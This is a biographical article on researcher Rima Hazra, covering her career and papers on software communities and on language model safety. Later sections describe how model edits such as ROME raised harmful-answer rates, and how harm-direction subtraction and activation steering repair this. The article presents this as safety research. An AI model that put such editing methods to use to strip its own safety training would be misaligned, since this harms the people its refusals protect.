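# Rima Hazra: career and research, from software communities to language model safety

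## Career, posts and collaborators

Rima Hazra is an Indian computer scientist who works on the safety of language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She is an assistant professor at the Institute for Advancing Intelligence (IAI) in Kolkata, according to her staff page (TCG CREST, *Rima Hazra*, as of August 2026). The institute does research in cryptology, pure mathematics and machine learning. It is one of six centres of TCG CREST (The Chatterjee Group Centres for Research and Education in Science and Technology), according to TCG CREST (2024).

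Her doctorate at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur was in information retrieval (finding documents that answer a query), natural language processing, and graph learning (learning from data where the links between items carry much of the information). She finished it in 2023, and her first papers on safety date from 2024.

### Terms used in the research

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions by predicting one word after another. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in use. The ten open models that Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested as tutors in *SafeTutors* had between 3.8 billion and 72 billion parameters each. Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while it processes a given text, so they differ from one question to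 the next. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the parameters.

Safety alignment means making a model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers mostly do this with extra training. Test-time alignment instead changes a finished model's parameters, activations or choice of words without another round of safety training. *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical method. The researchers fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, subtract the original parameters from the copy's, and keep only the largest differences. These differences represent how the copy became more harmful, so the researchers subtract a scaled version of them from the original model. A second model then steers the wording of the answers. Someone still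 has to train the harmful copy and the steering model, but the model that people actually use isn't retrained.

Researchers check such repairs by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find and fix its faults. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions that a model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Mukherjee (2025) reported a drop from about 60% to about 10% across several languages in *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk that covered one of the methods Hazra worked on. A low rate alone proves little, because a model that declines everything would score zero. Researchers are therefore also interested in over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Hazra's papers call this "over-safety".

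### The career record

Hazra's personal website lists her degrees and jobs up to April 2025, with start and end years for the degrees but only starting months for the jobs. She took a B.Tech in computer science at the West Bengal University of Technology from 2010 to 2014 and an M.Tech in information technology at the National Institute of Technology Durgapur from 2014 to 2016. She became a faculty associate at KIIT University in September 2016 and an assistant professor at the Institute of Engineering and Management, Kolkata, in August 2017. Her present post, which she took up nearly a decade later after earning a doctorate, is also an assistant professorship.

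Hazra studied for a doctorate at IIT Kharagpur from 2018 to 2023. In February 2022, Hazra also became a course instructor at Skill Lync, an Indian company that trains engineers online.

In May 2023 she moved to the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) as a postdoctoral researcher. The *People* page of DeCLaRe Lab, a language research group then at SUTD, describes her as a scientist working on misinformation detection. However, none of the papers she lists has misinformation in its title, and the two she wrote with the head of the lab are about the safety of language models.

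Hazra lists a remote visiting position at INSAIT, a computer science and AI institute in Sofia, dated February 2025, and "Independent Researcher", dated April 2025. Hazra gives no end dates, so it is unclear whether the INSAIT visit overlapped with the end of the SUTD post in Singapore.

She then worked as a senior postdoctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. The March 2026 version of TCG CREST's *Rima Hazra* mentions this post without dates. It probably began between April and December 2025, since *ProSocialAlign*, from that December, lists Eindhoven as her only affiliation. *SafeTutors*, from 2026, lists both Eindhoven and TCG CREST and gives an Eindhoven email address for her. She may not have held both jobs at once, because researchers often credit the place where they did the work, and by March 2026 TCG CREST already described the Eindhoven post as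 a previous one.

In March 2026, Hazra was a research scientist in TCG CREST's machine learning group. She was an assistant professor by July, when the institute had updated its page *Rima Hazra*, and it still used that title in a news item of 15 October.

In May 2026, the news section of Hazra's website had the heading "National University of Singapore", while other sections had "Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur". The site does not explain the Singapore heading, and its dated career list includes no post at that university. The heading may only reflect a collaboration, since TCG CREST names the National University of Singapore among her academic collaborators.

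The October news item was about Hazra's invitation to speak in the Early Career Highlights track of CODS 2026, a data science conference. ACM IKDD's *Call for Applications* gives each speaker in the track thirty minutes to survey their research to date, and limits the track to people who completed a doctorate after December 2020. Hazra had been a volunteer at the same conference series in 2019 and a senior volunteer in 2021.

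### Collaborators

Hazra has changed institutions several times since 2023, but her co-authors have changed much less, and most are at Kharagpur.

Hazra's longest-standing collaborator is Animesh Mukherjee, a professor of computer science at IIT Kharagpur. The department's newsletter, *Udbhabon*, reports Mukherjee's election as a fellow of the Indian National Academy of Engineering. Hazra doesn't name a doctoral supervisor on her site, but Mukherjee is the obvious candidate, as a co-author of all five papers she dates from 2019 to 2022. They kept working together after she left IIT Kharagpur. In April 2025, Mukherjee gave a talk on the group's safety research that covered four projects, all co-written by Hazra, and credited them to students and to collaborators at Microsoft in India.

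Somnath Banerjee was a doctoral student in the same department and is a co-author on nearly all of Hazra's safety papers. The two were already writing together in 2023, when they published a paper on duplicate questions in software forums. Banerjee's affiliations since then include Cisco Research and IIT Kharagpur, both listed in December 2025, and the Singapore Institute of Technology, listed on *SafeTutors*.

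Two younger co-authors began working with Hazra as undergraduates at IIT Kharagpur. Hazra lists Sayan Layek as a B.Tech student in mechanical engineering and Avik Halder as a fourth-year B.Tech student in electronics. Layek became a frequent co-author and shares equal credit with Banerjee for *ProSocialAlign*. Halder worked on fewer papers, mainly those on culture and on languages other than English.

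At SUTD, Hazra joined the DeCLaRe Lab (Deep Cognition and Language Research), headed by Soujanya Poria. According to the lab, Poria founded it in 2019 and it moved to Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, in 2025. Poria and Hazra wrote two papers together, both in 2024 and both with Hazra as first author. The other two authors on each were Layek and Banerjee, so half of each paper's team came from Kharagpur.

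Counts of Hazra's joint papers vary considerably by source. Her author page in the ACL Anthology lists eleven items up to late 2026, including a tutorial. The Anthology covers the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and related meetings. It leaves out the general AI conference AAAI, the social media conference ICWSM and the journals in which she has published, and it has none of her doctoral papers. Her own publication list has twenty-two entries from 2016 to about mid-2025.

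| Co-author | Role | ACL Anthology (11 items) | Hazra's own list (22 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somnath Banerjee | Doctoral student, IIT Kharagpur | 10 | 14 |
| Sayan Layek | Undergraduate, IIT Kharagpur | 7 | 11 |
| Animesh Mukherjee | Professor, IIT Kharagpur | 7 | 17 |
| Avik Halder | Undergraduate, IIT Kharagpur | 2 | 3 |
| Soujanya Poria | Head of the DeCLaRe Lab | 2 | 2 |

Based on the Anthology's figures, Banerjee looks like Hazra's main collaborator, and Mukherjee is tied with Layek. Mukherjee ranks first on the longer list because it includes Hazra's doctoral years.

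In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is generally expected to be the senior researcher who guided the project. Hazra is first on three of the eleven Anthology items and Banerjee on six. Hazra is last on several others, including *ProSocialAlign*. Much of the research described below is therefore group work, and in a good part of it her role was probably closer to supervising than to running the experiments.

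Hazra's new collaborators in the Eindhoven period included Mykola Pechenizkiy, a co-author of both *ProSocialAlign* and *SafeTutors*, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, a co-author of *SafeTutors*. Hazra also lists Soumen Chakrabarti of IIT Bombay and Pawan Goyal of IIT Kharagpur as collaborators from the doctoral years.

### Grants, teaching and mentoring

TCG CREST lists four awards, all since 2024. That year, Hazra and Mukherjee received the Microsoft Academic Partnership Grant, worth about 15 lakh (1.5 million) rupees, for work on AI safety. Their proposal was one of five that Microsoft selected in India. Google's PaliGemma award, also from 2024 and named after a Google model that handles images as well as text, was worth about 15,000 US dollars. Hazra describes it as credit for Google's cloud computing service.

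Hazra's largest grant, about 1 crore (10 million) rupees, came in 2025 from the Anusandhan National Research Foundation (ANRF), the Indian government's research funder. It is more than six times the size of the Microsoft grant. The project, "Subtle Logic, Serious Risk: Uncovering Reasoning-Based Exploits in LLMs", concerns attacks that use a model's reasoning ability to defeat its safety training. Hazra had already co-written a paper on one such attack with Rachneet Sachdeva and Iryna Gurevych. TCG CREST describes the grant as joint but doesn't name the partners. Banerjee's *News* lists an ANRF grant of the same type and size, in collaboration with Mukherjee, under 15 December 2025. This is almost certainly the same grant. Hazra's fourth award, about 5,000 dollars of Google Cloud support in 2025, also resembles an entry of Banerjee's from January 2026.

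She has recorded only occasional teaching since her doctorate. In 2024 she spoke on AI safety at an Association for Computing Machinery summer school and gave two guest lectures on safety alignment in a language processing course at IIT Kharagpur. In December 2025 she taught a half-day tutorial with Banerjee and Mukherjee in Mumbai, at AACL, the Asia-Pacific meeting of computational linguists. It covered ways of getting round a model's safety training, in one language or several and through images, followed by defences and methods of testing them. The three based the tutorial mainly on their own papers.

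She also reviews for most of the conferences where she publishes. In 2026 she became an area chair, overseeing other reviewers in the review system that the computational linguistics conferences share.

TCG CREST credits her with mentoring more than twelve bachelor's and master's students, and two doctoral students at IIT Kharagpur. One of the doctoral students, Banerjee, has submitted a thesis entitled *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe*, and Banerjee and Mukherjee (2026) summarise the research under the same title. Banerjee is also Hazra's most frequent co-author in the Anthology.

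## Doctoral research at IIT Kharagpur and first work with language models

Hazra's doctoral research was about software communities and scientific publishing, and most of the papers use a similar method. She and her co-authors used the records that a community produces, such as bug reports, questions or research papers, to make useful predictions, such as which programs will have the most bugs. They also built a network from those records, for example by linking programs that need each other to run. They then tested whether adding information from the network made the predictions more accurate. It usually did, but only slightly.

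### Studies of scientific publishing

Hazra's earliest listed paper, from 2016, is about telling apart researchers who share a name. Her first doctoral papers were also about scientific publishing. In *The rise and rise of interdisciplinary research*, Hazra, Singh and colleagues (2019) studied citations among physics, mathematics and computer science in more than 1.2 million papers from the online archive arXiv. They found that physicists and mathematicians cited computer science much more over time, and that mathematicians' citations of machine learning grew especially fast. The evidence for the early years is limited because the filtered data included only 86 computer science papers from 1995 to 1999.

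Hazra, Singh and colleagues tried to reproduce these patterns with simulations in *Modeling interdisciplinary interactions among Physics, Mathematics & Computer Science* (2023). In the simplest simulation, new papers mostly cite papers that are already popular. The most accurate one added a rule that a citation meant for an old paper can pass to a newer paper that cites it. This lowered the overall mismatch with the real citations from 2.28 to 1.84, where zero is a perfect match.

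Between those two studies, Hazra, Aryan and colleagues published one on peer review, *Characterising authors on the extent of their paper acceptance* (2020). They divided more than 20,000 physicists into three groups by how often the *Journal of High Energy Physics* accepted their papers. A model could predict an author's group fairly well from information about their first three years, including their place in networks of co-authors, citations and shared reviewers. The researchers also found that the most successful authors had a narrower set of reviewers and editors, and warned that this could be unfair to others. But there may be a more innocent explanation, since these authors also wrote on fewer topics, and a narrow topic has fewer qualified reviewers.

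### Bugs and developers in Ubuntu

Ubuntu is a free operating system based on Linux. It consists of thousands of separate pieces of software, called packages, many of which depend on others to work. Volunteers and companies maintain them without much central direction, so it helps to know in advance which packages will need attention.

For *Joint Autoregressive and Graph Models for Software and Developer Social Networks* (2021), Hazra, Aggarwal and colleagues collected the history of 20 Ubuntu releases up to April 2017. By the end of that period, the data covered over 25,000 packages, 3,800 developers and 280,000 bug reports. The researchers assigned each bug to a release if someone had reported it within six months of that release.

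Their first task was to rank packages by how many bugs each would have in the next release. They started with each package's bug counts in the last two releases and its size in the previous and new releases. Size matters because a package that has grown probably contains new code, which may have new bugs.

The researchers then added four numbers from the network. Two were the highest and median bug counts in the previous release among the packages that depend on the package in question. The other two were the same figures for the packages it depends on. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, then predicted the bug count from all eight numbers.

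One example is systemd, a package that starts and manages other programs. It had 15 bugs in the Yakkety Yak release and 21 in the next, Zesty Zapus. A linked package, linux, had 60 bugs in Yakkety Yak, and the researchers suggested that these might explain the rise. But systemd had also grown from 4.43 to 6.12 megabytes, and they used the same rise in bugs to argue for including package size. The example therefore can't show whether linux's bugs or systemd's growth was responsible. Across the whole dataset, a package's bugs correlated only weakly with the earlier bugs of its neighbours, at about 0.18 to 0.28.

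The researchers scored the predictions using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For Zesty Zapus, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.35 without the network and 0.38 with it. For the top 25 packages, where developers would probably look first, adding the network raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.60. The improvement on the full list is statistically significant, but with thousands of packages even a small difference can be statistically significant.

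The second task was to recommend developers for each package. The researchers evaluated models by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each package, a model scores 1 if the right developer is first in its list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The MRR is the average score over all packages.

The basic model was limited to people who had already worked on the package. It used the number of bugs they had fixed, the urgency of their past work, and whether they had worked on the package in the previous release. The network version also included people who had worked on linked packages, on the assumption that they would have some of the right skills.

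| Ubuntu release | Bug ranking, history only (Spearman) | Bug ranking, with network (Spearman) | Developers, best baseline (MRR) | Developers, history only (MRR) | Developers, with network (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wily Werewolf | 0.447 | 0.454 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.763 |
| Yakkety Yak | 0.260 | 0.276 | 0.607 | 0.628 | 0.642 |
| Zesty Zapus | 0.354 | 0.380 | 0.772 | 0.788 | 0.793 |

The best baseline simply recommended whoever had worked on the package in the last release. It scored 0.772 for Zesty Zapus, because most packages have one maintainer who tends to stay. The basic model scored 0.788, and the network raised this only to 0.793.

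The network could have helped more than it did. Some packages get a developer who has never worked on them before, so the basic model couldn't have scored above about 0.81 even with perfect ranking. Adding people from linked packages raised that limit to about 0.84, but the model rarely picked the right developer from among those added. The simple baseline scored 0.785 with the same wider pool, and the researchers reported no statistically significant difference between it and their network model for this release.

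A year later, Hazra, Dwivedi and Mukherjee (2022), in *Is this bug severe?*, used a similar approach to predict "bug heat", a score that Ubuntu's bug tracker gives each bug, which includes 250 points for a security issue and 4 for every affected user. They linked bugs that affected the same package. When trained on only 291 bugs, the best network model had an average error of 0.85, compared with 1.18 for a model that used only the text of the reports and comments. With 70% of the training data, however, text alone did slightly better than any network model. This suggests that a network helps mainly when there are few examples to learn from. Oddly, though, every model did worse with 70% of the data than with 50%.

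### Duplicate questions on Ask Ubuntu

Ask Ubuntu is a website where users answer each other's questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Many new questions have already been answered there, and experienced users vote on whether to close them as duplicates. Closing a question usually takes five votes, and about 40% of duplicates wait more than five days to be closed.

Hazra, Saha and colleagues built a system that finds the earlier version of a new question (*Duplicate Question Retrieval and Confirmation Time Prediction in Software Communities*, 2023). It first turns each question's title and body into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers.

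The network in this study links tags, such as the name of a program, that users often attach to the same questions. The researchers turned each tag into a list of 64 numbers based on its place in the network. For each question, they added the numbers for its most common tag to the numbers for its text.

They trained the system on triplets, each consisting of a question, its duplicate and a question that isn't a duplicate. Training moves the first two closer together and pushes the third away. A random third question would usually be too easy to tell apart, such as one about printers when the original is about passwords, so they chose "hard negatives", which are on a similar subject and share as many tags as possible with the original question.

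Comparing a new question with all of the roughly 300,000 earlier ones would take too long, so the system considers only answered questions with similar tags and a similar title, about 5,900 on average. In 37% of cases, this filter removes the right answer before the ranking starts.

On 485 test questions, adding the tag network to the text raised the MRR from 9.45% to 11.10%, a gain of about a sixth, which is larger than in the Ubuntu study. The best existing method they tested, a standard keyword search, scored 6.06%. The network also raised the share of questions with the true duplicate in the top ten from 15.9% to 18.4%, but a moderator who looked at ten suggestions would still miss the duplicate more than four times out of five. All of the test questions had a duplicate, so the results don't show how the system would handle a question without one.

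The network helped most when a title was short and vague. For a question titled "Ubuntu Live USB boot problem", it moved the true duplicate from 3,621st place to 59th. With longer, more detailed titles it sometimes made the ranking worse, and in one case the duplicate dropped from 62nd to 147th. The researchers picked these examples, but they make sense, because a tag adds little to a title that already explains the problem.

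They also tried to predict how long each pair would take to be confirmed as duplicates, so that moderators could deal with the slow ones first. The predictions correlated only weakly with the actual delays, and adding the network barely helped (the Spearman correlation was 0.208 with text alone and 0.213 with the network). The correlation may be weak partly because the researchers had to measure each delay from when the newer question was posted, so it includes the time before anyone noticed the duplicate. The delay probably also depends on how busy the moderators are, which can't be inferred from a question's text.

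### First work with language models

Hazra's first papers on large language models were still about software communities. In December 2023, after she moved to Singapore, *Redefining Developer Assistance* (Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) presented DevAssistLlama, a model to help software developers with tasks other than writing code. Hazra was the last author, and Sam Conrad Joyce was the only other author from SUTD.

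The team fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, on 45,000 examples. The tasks included answering technical questions, ranking answers, deciding whether two questions are related, and named entity recognition (finding and labelling names in a text). The team included some examples where the text didn't contain the requested kind of name, so that the model would learn to give an empty answer instead of inventing a name.

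The researchers wrote that DevAssistLlama was better at these tasks than other models, including ChatGPT, and their results mostly support this. They scored several tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. At identifying names in text from the code-sharing site GitHub, DevAssistLlama scored 0.607 and ChatGPT 0.300, but ChatGPT did much better on Wikipedia articles about software, with 0.450 against 0.272. Another open model, Vicuna, was the best at recognising related questions, with 0.899 against DevAssistLlama's 0.869. DevAssistLlama also had the advantage of training on examples from most of the datasets used in the test.

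One of these datasets came from *DistALANER* (Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues, 2024), a closely related project that reused the Ubuntu bug reports to train models to recognise nine kinds of names, including packages, commands and error messages. Getting experts to label enough reports by hand would be expensive, so the researchers made long lists of known names and labelled every match automatically. Some labels were wrong because a word like "find" is both a Linux command and an ordinary verb. The researchers removed many of these mistakes with grammar rules, and people checked a few thousand doubtful cases.

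The best model was based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. With the automatic labels, it found 48% of the names that experts had marked in the test reports, compared with only 11% when it was trained on about fifty hand-labelled reports alone.

The study's comparison with larger models is less convincing. The BERT-based model had an F1 score of 0.471, while GPT-4 scored 0.091 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.002, both without training on the task. But in the DevAssistLlama study, ChatGPT, also a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.350 on data from the same project. The difference is probably due to the instructions, which in *DistALANER* also required the models to give the exact position of each name in the text. The researchers noted that the GPT models were better at identifying names than at locating them.

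Hazra's older interest in networks is clearest in a third project, GraphContextGen, which answers technical questions. Banerjee, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Context Matters*, tested it on questions from Ask Ubuntu and two similar websites. It works in three steps:

1. The system links earlier questions with similar embeddings, adds the new question to this network, and uses a version of PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, to find the two most relevant earlier questions.
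2. It extracts facts from those questions and their answers, and adds related facts from Wikidata, a public database.
3. It gives all of this to a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which writes the answer.

The researchers compared the answers with those that users had accepted on the websites, using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. On Ask Ubuntu, the fine-tuned model scored 0.815 without earlier questions. It scored 0.833 when the system found earlier questions by comparing texts directly and added the extra facts, and 0.840 when the system used the network instead of direct comparison. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model relevant material, and the network added little more. On the other two sites, using the network raised the score by 0.003 and 0.008 over direct comparison.

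On a separate measure of factual agreement, the network version scored slightly higher on two of the sites and slightly lower on the third. Each site had fewer than 250 test questions, and the researchers reported statistical significance only against older methods that didn't use large language models, so differences this small could be due to chance. They released the paper in January 2024, the same month as Hazra's first paper on language model safety.

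## The turn to safety in Singapore: damage from model editing and a repair

Hazra began working on safety in Singapore. DeCLaRe Lab listed her under misinformation detection, but other members were already studying how language models respond to harmful questions. In 2023 Poria and Rishabh Bhardwaj, a doctoral student at the lab, released HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions on ten subjects for testing language models.

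Hazra's first safety paper appeared in January 2024, a month after the one on DevAssistLlama. The news section of her website lists no new papers about software after early 2024.

The January paper described how model editing can damage a model's safety training. A second paper, later in 2024, described a way to repair unsafe models, including edited ones. These are the two papers she wrote with Poria. A governance grant from AI Singapore, a national research programme, helped fund the second.

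### Model editing

A language model's knowledge goes out of date after training, and retraining a large model to correct one fact would be very expensive. Model editing instead changes a few parameters so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of correcting a model's answer about which company Tim Cook heads from Google to Apple.

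Hazra's team mainly used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When a text mentions Tim Cook, the layer receives one pattern of activations and turns it into another that carries information about him. ROME first finds the output pattern that would make the model answer "Apple". It then changes the layer's parameters so that the Tim Cook pattern produces that output, while changing the outputs for other subjects as little as possible.

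A good edit also works when someone rewords the question, and it doesn't change unrelated answers. Researchers usually check for unwanted changes by asking the model about unrelated facts. Hazra's team wanted to know whether an edit could also affect a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### The effect of harmful edits

In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), Hazra, Layek and colleagues tested this with NicheHazardQA, a new set of 500 harmful questions. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those that a more cautious model objected to answering. The set has 378 questions on six topics and a mixture of 122 others, which the researchers left out of the experiment.

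The main experiment used a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (Llama-2-7B). For each topic, the researchers edited the model once, using one of the questions and a harmful answer to it. They then asked both the original and the edited model the topic's other questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. For each question, the harmful answers could come from both models, only the edited one, only the original, or neither.

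| Topic | Harmful before | Harmful both times | Newly harmful | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 24.6% | 21.9% | 31.5% | 53.4% |
| Fake news and propaganda | 30.1% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 66.0% |
| Cruelty and violence | 30.7% | 30.7% | 21.7% | 52.5% |
| Conspiracy theories and paranoia | 19.5% | 19.5% | 47.8% | 67.3% |
| Controlling learners' thoughts and emotions | 30.7% | 23.0% | 15.3% | 38.4% |
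| Advanced technology to create weapons | 35.3% | 34.1% | 40.2% | 74.3% |
| Average | 28.5% | 25.6% | 33.0% | 58.7% |

On weapons, for example, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.3% before the edit to 74.3% after it. Of all the answers on that topic, 34.1% were harmful both times, 40.2% were newly harmful, and only about 1% went from harmful to acceptable. Across the six topics, an average of 33% of the answers went from acceptable to harmful.

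The edits barely changed the model's general knowledge. Llama-2-7B scored 46.86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the edited models scored between 46.61% and 46.85%. A developer who tested an edited model only on an exam like this would miss the damage.

The damage was mostly limited to the topic of the edit. When the researchers asked each edited model 150 questions from the other topics, an average of 14% of the answers were newly harmful, but almost as many improved, so the overall share of harmful answers rose only from 31.4% to 33.8%. Hazra and colleagues therefore suggested editing as a form of red-teaming that takes few resources and tests one topic at a time.

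Those figures also show a problem with the 33% headline rate, which counts changes in one direction only. This makes little difference for Llama-2-7B on the topic of the edit, where the total rose by about 30 points. It matters much more for the other models in the study:

| Model and editing method | Newly harmful | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 33.0% | 28.5% | 58.7% |
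| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 21.2% | 28.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, ROME | 13.2% | 9.1% | 15.8% |
| Gemma-7B, ROME | 18.9% | 16.2% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 13.5% | 30.0% | 32.8% |

For Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, 13.45% of the answers were newly harmful, but the total rose by less than three percentage points. Harmful answers became less common on some topics. Mistral's fell from 47.2% to 23.5% on fake news, and those of Google's Gemma fell from 37.3% to 8.5% on weapons. The very large increase occurred only when Llama-2-7B was edited with ROME. With MEMIT, a related editing method, the same model's total rose by seven points.

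Some of these changes are probably noise. The topics have only 41 to 83 questions each, and the main results come from one edit per topic. Before any editing, Llama-2-7B answered 19.5% of the conspiracy questions harmfully in the main experiment and 33.3% in the comparison with MEMIT, although the model was the same and the questions should have been nearly the same. When the team made harmful edits again for its second paper, *Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers on NicheHazardQA rose from 31.6% to 46.9%, about half the rise in the first paper.

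A harmful edit still quite likely makes Llama-2-7B less safe on the topic of the edit, since safety got worse on all six topics in both papers. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other models.

### The effect of harmless edits

The first paper presents it as a paradox that adding accurate information to a model can make it unsafe. But the information added was harmful answers to harmful questions, so it isn't very surprising that a model changed to answer one such question will answer similar ones. The experiment doesn't show that correcting the name of a company's chief executive would have the same effect.

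The second paper has some evidence on this. Hazra and colleagues put together NoIntentEdit, a set of about 40 harmless questions and answers for use as edits. The questions include how many hours adults should sleep and what the long-term effects of bullying are. The researchers were thinking of organisations that might edit a model to reflect their own culture or point of view, without meaning any harm. In one example, the model had declined to explain how to control people through fear, but it answered after the edit about bullying.

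The team measured the effect of such edits on Llama-2-7B with five sets of harmful questions, and did the same for harmful edits:

| Test set | No edit | Harmless edit | Harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 19.8% | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| DangerousQA | 8.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| HarmfulQA | 24.0% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 38.4% | 46.9% |
| HEx-PHI | 42.4% | 43.6% | 45.5% |

Harmless edits raised the attack success rate on every set, but only by one to seven points. Harmful edits were clearly worse than harmless ones only on NicheHazardQA, and on AdvBench they did less damage. This suggests that editing may weaken a model's safety training slightly whatever the content, and that harmful content doesn't always add to the damage. But the researchers compiled NoIntentEdit to show that harmless edits can cause damage, and many of its questions are close to sensitive subjects,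 so an ordinary factual correction would probably do less damage.

Li and colleagues, an independent team based mostly in Guangzhou, tested ordinary factual edits from a standard dataset and concluded that even a few dozen can make a model less safe. Before editing, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 30.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true statements over common misconceptions. Its score fell to 29.2% after one edit with ROME, 29.1% after twenty and 25.0% after fifty.

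The lower TruthfulQA score may not reflect anything specific to safety, because by fifty edits the model had deteriorated in general, with its MMLU score down from 45% to 27%. After a hundred edits it scored almost zero on MMLU, yet its TruthfulQA score had recovered to 29.7%. The tests also didn't include harmful requests. In the other safety test, ToxiGen, a model classifies statements as hateful or not, and the unedited model scored 52%, about what it would get by guessing. The study is good evidence that many edits damage a model and that one ordinary edit changes these scores very little, but it gives little indication of whether edited models still decline harmful requests.

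### Safety Arithmetic

The repair method in the second paper, Safety Arithmetic, first changes a model's parameters and then its activations. The researchers applied it to ordinary chat models, models fine-tuned for mathematics or programming, and edited models.

The first step, harm direction removal, is the same kind of subtraction that *ProSocialAlign* later used. The researchers fine-tuned the harmful copy on the questions in NicheHazardQA with harmful answers, and then calculated:

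τ = θ(harmful copy) − θ(original)

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and τ is the "harm direction", the change that made the copy harmful. Most of the differences are small and may have little to do with harm, so the researchers kept the largest 10% and set the rest to zero. This gives a trimmed version, τ′. They subtracted it from the model they wanted to repair:

θ(repaired) = θ(target) − λτ′

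The number λ controls the strength of the change, and the researchers used values from 2 to 3.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has three parameters, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80, and that the harmful copy's are 0.53, −0.60 and 0.81. The differences are 0.03, −0.40 and 0.01. Keeping only the largest in magnitude gives 0, −0.40 and 0. If λ is 2, the repair raises the original model's second parameter by 0.80, twice the amount it fell in the harmful copy, so the repaired parameters are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. A real model has billions of parameters, and the method changes hundreds of millions of them.

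The second step adds a "safety vector" to the model's activations. To make it, the researchers took about 30 harmful questions and paired each with both a harmful answer and a safe one. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activations in every layer at the end of each text, and subtracted the harmful version's activations from the safe version's. The safety vector, v, is the main direction of these differences. While the repaired model is answering a question, the method adds a small multiple of the vector to the activations h in each layer:

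h′ = h + αv

The researchers set α, the strength, to 0.12. They then rescaled the result to its original length, so that the activations would change direction without becoming larger or smaller overall:

h″ = h′ × ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

The symbol ‖h‖ means the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For edited models, the researchers limited the first step to the edited layer and the layers next to it.

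### How well the repair works

The clearest test is probably AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions that the researchers didn't use to build the repair. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4, and how often the models refused harmless questions from another test, XSTest. For the edited model, "before" means after a harmless edit but before the repair.

| Model | Before | Harm removal only | Safety vector only | Both steps | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, both steps |
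|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 6.2% | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 39.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 79.6% | 51.4% | 79.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| LlamaMath (mathematics) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 7.4% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca (programming) | 92.2% | 62.1% | 88.1% | 51.5% | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| Edited Llama-2-7B | 25.2% | 12.3% | 15.4% | 6.0% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

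Using both steps worked better than using either alone for all six models. The safety vector alone had no effect on WizardMath, but adding it after harm removal lowered the rate from 51.4% to 37.7%, possibly because the researchers recomputed the vector from the partly repaired model. The repair more than reversed the damage to the edited model, whose final rate was 6.0%, compared with 19.8% before any editing.

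Trimming the harm direction helped the ordinary chat models. When the researchers subtracted the whole difference instead of the largest 10%, Llama-2-7B's rate rose slightly, from 19.8% to 21.7%. But for the fine-tuned models WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca, the untrimmed version did slightly better on AdvBench.

The repair generally didn't make models refuse more harmless questions. Over-refusal fell for four of the six models, stayed the same for the edited model, and rose slightly for Mistral-7B. The percentages are consistent with a test of 230 questions; if so, the rise would be one extra refusal.

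The figures show a small loss of general ability, although the researchers reported none. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell from 46.9% to 45.6%, Mistral-7B's from 62.0% to 60.1%, and WizardMath's score on school mathematics problems from 82% to 81%. These losses seem small compared with the large reduction in harmful answers. Llama-2-7B also improved on TruthfulQA, from 45.1% to 61.5%.

The results on NicheHazardQA are less informative because the researchers trained the harmful copy on all of that dataset's questions. Llama-2-7B's rate there fell from 31.6% to 5.7%, which could partly reflect this overlap, but the overlap can't explain the improvement on AdvBench. The choice of examples for the safety vector doesn't seem critical, since Llama-2-7B's rate on AdvBench was 7.1% instead of 6.2% when the team built the vector from a different set of harmful questions.

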